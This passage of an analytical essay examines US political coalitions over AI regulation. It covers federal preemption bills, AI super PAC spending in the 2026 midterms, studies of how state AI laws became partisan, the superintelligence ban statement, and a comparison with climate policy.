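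Obernolte and Trahan also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce their general laws, regulate businesses that use AI and protect minors. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption," which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

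Supporters of preemption have repeatedly offered to exempt child safety laws. The compromise between Cruz and Blackburn partly exempted them, and Trump ordered his advisers to leave them out of the preemption they would recommend to Congress. This is a sensible way to divide the opposition, because protecting children is the concern its members share most widely. If parents and religious conservatives accepted such an exemption and stopped opposing preemption, unions and people worried about dangerous models would lose their most popular allies. Blackburn's brief acceptance of the 2025 compromise suggests that the tactic could work.

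### Republican disputes in Florida and Utah

Trump's views on AI seem to have more influence over Republican officeholders than over Republican voters. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and child protection plans. In February 2026 the White House told state Senate leaders that it opposed the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill stalled in the Republican-controlled legislature.

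In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed his own AI rules in December 2025 and argued that a president can't overrule state legislatures by executive order. Leaders of the Republican-controlled state House preferred to leave AI regulation to the federal government. KERA News (2026) reported that Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC, funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, Trump's choice to succeed DeSantis.

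Politicians depend on a president for endorsements and federal money in a way that voters don't, which may explain why many deferred to the president while most Republican voters still favored regulation. This dependence also means that an alliance with broad public support can lose in a state where one party controls the government. DeSantis and Fiefia, both conservatives, defended state authority, an argument their party has long used against Democratic presidents but that was less effective against a Republican one.

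### Election spending and the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit that opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards," according to KERA News.

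Industry money did not dominate. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses another tracker that counted $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that favor safety rules or attack the industry on populist grounds.

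These are some of the races that Sataua (2026) examined in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First, about $15 million for Alex Bores; Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Industry groups, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost by 4 points |
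| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $0.3 million for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won by 7 points |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First, $0.9 million for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won by 5 points |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $0.6 million for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |

A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI fight supported them. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and in the closest races most Republicans supported by either network lost. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat with industry support beat the Republican supported by Public First, even though Public First had spent more than three times as much on the race. That result would be odd if voters had mainly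 been punishing the AI industry's allies.

Two populist anti-industry groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost, according to Gage, but this record is also less impressive than it looks. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that AI-skeptic groups as a whole had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. If most of the 11 were Republicans, many would have lost anyway in a good year for Democrats. Even Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), who write for the Center for AI Safety, which favors regulation, say in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results.

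Local votes on data centers are better evidence of opposition to the industry, because a ballot measure has no party label. The industry's side lost 40 of 41 measures. But these votes took place where opponents or officials had already put a data center on the ballot, and they did not concern testing or liability.

Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Micah Lasher, who beat him, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by defeating Bores. Molly White, who runs the tracker that Stan cites, argued in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that these groups mainly want to send a message to other candidates. If she is right, a politician considering a testing bill might pay more attention to the $8 million than to who won.

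Industry groups did not always campaign on AI. Before the March primary in Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned supporting technology investment to "defeat China," but it never referred explicitly to AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination, but his victory is poor evidence of support for light regulation because the advertisement didn't campaign on it. The omission doesn't prove that the group thought its position on AI was unpopular, since super PACs often advertise on whatever subject will help their candidate.

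### How AI rules became partisan in some states

Some state legislatures had already seen agreement on AI turn into party conflict. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws that three states had enacted since 2019. They identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which "policy subsystem" they place the issue in. A policy subsystem is an established area of politics, such as policing or insurance, with its own advocates and party positions. It differs from a venue, the institution that makes the decision, because the same committee can treat facial recognition as a matter of policing or of education.

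| State law | Problem stressed | Tool | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Secret formulas | Public access to data and documents | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment to the same law | Racial bias in hiring | Reporting applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
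| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Testing and reporting by insurers | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several, including discrimination | Pause on new purchases by police and schools | Republicans divided |

The Idaho bill originally required proof that the risk scores were free of racial bias. When opponents denied that the bias existed, the Republican sponsor argued instead that nobody could see how the scores worked, and the legislature dropped the requirement. The bail industry, which stood to lose business if courts used the scores instead of cash bail, helped draft the bill. An industry threatened by AI can therefore bring Republicans into an alliance for rules.

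Witnesses may have affected how partisan the votes on Colorado's two bills were. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed the pricing bill, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. In 2022, six academics spoke or wrote in favor of restricting facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed the bill. The 2022 bill set stricter rules, so strictness alone can't explain why the 2021 vote was more partisan.

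Jacobson and colleagues call some of the early agreement a "pseudo-consensus." In their survey, 65 percent of legislators wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no significant party difference, but 67 percent of Democrats and only 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to something softer. A Republican may vote for a notice requirement to prevent stronger rules, while a Democrat may vote for it as a first step toward them. The survey received only 129 responses to more than 7,000 invitations, and the 29-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points. The case studies also leave out bills that failed, where party conflict may have done the most damage.

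Party differences over AI regulation can shrink. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. If each party made up about two-fifths of each sample, chance would not easily produce a narrowing that large. Democrats had less room to rise, but the Republican increase is still striking because it came before any large campaign aimed at conservatives. Experience with a new technology, or news about it, may change a coalition more than a well-chosen message does.

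The same survey supports the emphasis on policy tools. Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but differed more over how to respond. Both waves of the survey came before Trump's second term, the moratorium and the dispute over data centers, so the results describe an earlier period.

Data centers may be pulling AI into a policy area where the parties already disagree. When *Newsweek* rated every member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, Rouhandeh reports. On AI issues overall, the ratings were mostly mixed within each party. Electricity, land and pollution have divided politicians for decades, so it makes sense that data centers would divide them sooner than audits of AI models would. Republican and Democratic voters are much closer to each other on data centers than their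 representatives are.

### The statement on superintelligence

Less than four months after the moratorium failed, Bannon joined an even broader alliance by signing the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

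The preamble gave reasons that could appeal to nearly everyone, from economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control to national security risks and extinction. Signatories added their own reasons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, presented the demand as a basic safety requirement for a technology that might kill everyone. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to products that imitate people and exploit children. Religious objections were also common among people around Bannon. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among the "most blasphemous endeavors."

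The demand is a single 30-word sentence. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree that the ban can safely end, how a government would recognize superintelligence in development, or who would stop a company in another country. Mary Robinson, a former United Nations human rights chief, could sign it, and so could a nationalist who distrusts the United Nations. Under a treaty, they would have to decide how much power to give an international inspector. Congress has not enacted such a ban, so the signatories have not yet had to make that decision.

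The statement shows that people can make the same demand for very different reasons. Because people volunteered to sign, it doesn't show that listing all those reasons attracted more support than a single reason would have. It also doesn't show whether Beck's listeners or Rice's colleagues agreed. Even people who share a fear of extinction disagree about what to do. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to make sure the most responsible developers stay in the lead. Anthropic's money for Public First is consistent with the second strategy, but someone who signed the statement might not want to rely on a company that builds ever more powerful models.

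### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that researchers worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its long-term dangers work together on selected policies both groups wanted, while keeping their separate views. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had observed that judges can agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the principles behind it.

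The case for such an agreement is largely practical. People won't soon agree on whether AI could end humanity or whether work is sacred, and a legislature can't wait until they do. One rule can also serve several purposes. Independent audits could check hiring systems for racial bias and large models for dangerous biological knowledge, so a civil rights lawyer and a biosecurity expert could both support an audit law.

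Allies may start to disagree when somebody has to write the law. Suppose the new agency can afford 50 inspectors. The lawyer wants them to examine employers, and the biosecurity expert wants them to examine AI developers. Their agreement doesn't settle which comes first, because it deliberately left out the principles that would rank the two. A legislative trade creates the same problem when it gives one ally what she wants by taking away something another ally values.

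| Proposal | What allies had to decide | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho bill, 2019 | Whether to insist on proof that scores were unbiased | Supporters dropped it and won unanimous passage |
| Moratorium, June 2025 | Only whether to oppose it | The alliance held |
| Compromise between Cruz and Blackburn, June 2025 | Whether exemptions justified a five-year freeze | Blackburn agreed to it, then abandoned it |
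| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Whether federal audits justified a three-year freeze | Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Which state laws to protect | Trahan proposed keeping every stronger one |

These cases mostly support the objection. The alliance was strongest when it only had to block the moratorium, because that left every state law in place and nobody had to rank them. An important member briefly accepted one proposal that offered some members a benefit at others' expense, and another such proposal divided even the Democrats. But a conflict over priorities didn't have to end in collapse. Idaho passed a law because supporters gave up one of their aims, so people who wanted transparency succeeded at the expense of those who mainly cared about racial bias.

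The alliance may also have had more success blocking laws than writing them because American institutions make almost any law harder to pass than to stop. An alliance with fully shared principles might have the same record. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise is more telling because it tested whether members would stay together when one of them was offered a deal. Outside pressure soon ended the compromise. Moral conviction can make people slightly less willing to compromise, which might help an alliance in such moments but would be a problem when it tries to pass a bill of its own.

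Floor preemption is meant to avoid this problem. If Congress neglected hiring bias, for example, allies who cared about it could still pass stronger laws in their own states. But companies want a federal law largely to avoid 50 different sets of rules, as The Next Web (2026) reports. A floor would still leave them with different state rules, so it could hold the alliance together but lose the Republicans and companies whose support would help the bill become law. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law counts as stronger if it is stricter than the federal law on audits but looser on reporting.

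### The comparison with climate policy

The history of climate policy shows how quickly agreement can disappear. In 1988 George H. W. Bush campaigned on fighting the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 the Senate approved a United Nations climate treaty with bipartisan support. Five years later senators voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any further agreement that exempted developing countries, such as China, from new commitments or seriously harmed the American economy. Some of them wanted no agreement, and others, including the Democrat John Kerry, wanted a better one. Like the vote on the moratorium, this was a nearly unanimous rejection by people with different aims, and it gave little sign of the division that followed.

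In 1997, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans said so. In 2009, only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, and the Senate never passed it. The change fits the account by Jacobson and colleagues fairly well. The proposed policies had become more costly, Al Gore had become the issue's most famous advocate, energy companies had organized against limits, and opponents had tied the subject to older arguments about taxes and the size of government.

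AI policy has some of the same features. Proposals have moved from notices to audits, Trump has tied his economic program to the AI industry, and opponents of rules warn that China will benefit. But the industries differ. Fossil fuel production supports many jobs in Republican states, and most fossil fuel companies resisted strict limits. AI companies are concentrated in heavily Democratic California, many conservatives distrust them, and at least one large developer funds pro-regulation campaigns.

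Limits on emissions threatened to raise energy prices for nearly everyone, while an AI testing law would directly burden only a small number of companies. Opponents of data centers argue that restricting AI would keep electricity bills down. Climate change also seemed distant to many voters in the 1990s, whereas parents can already see what a chatbot tells their child.

Comparing AI only with an issue that became partisan also makes division seem more certain than it is. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, a law against nonconsensual sexual images, including AI fakes, with wide support from both parties. The law had a narrow purpose, protected sympathetic victims and had Melania Trump's endorsement. A law on testing advanced models would be broader, and the people it protected would be harder to picture.

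The next Congress could produce a clearer test. From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers while Trump remains president. If they pass an AI testing law and he vetoes it, Republican voters will get a much stronger party cue about safety rules than any they have had so far. If enough Republicans vote to override the veto, the alliance will have agreed for the first time on the contents of a broad federal AI law.
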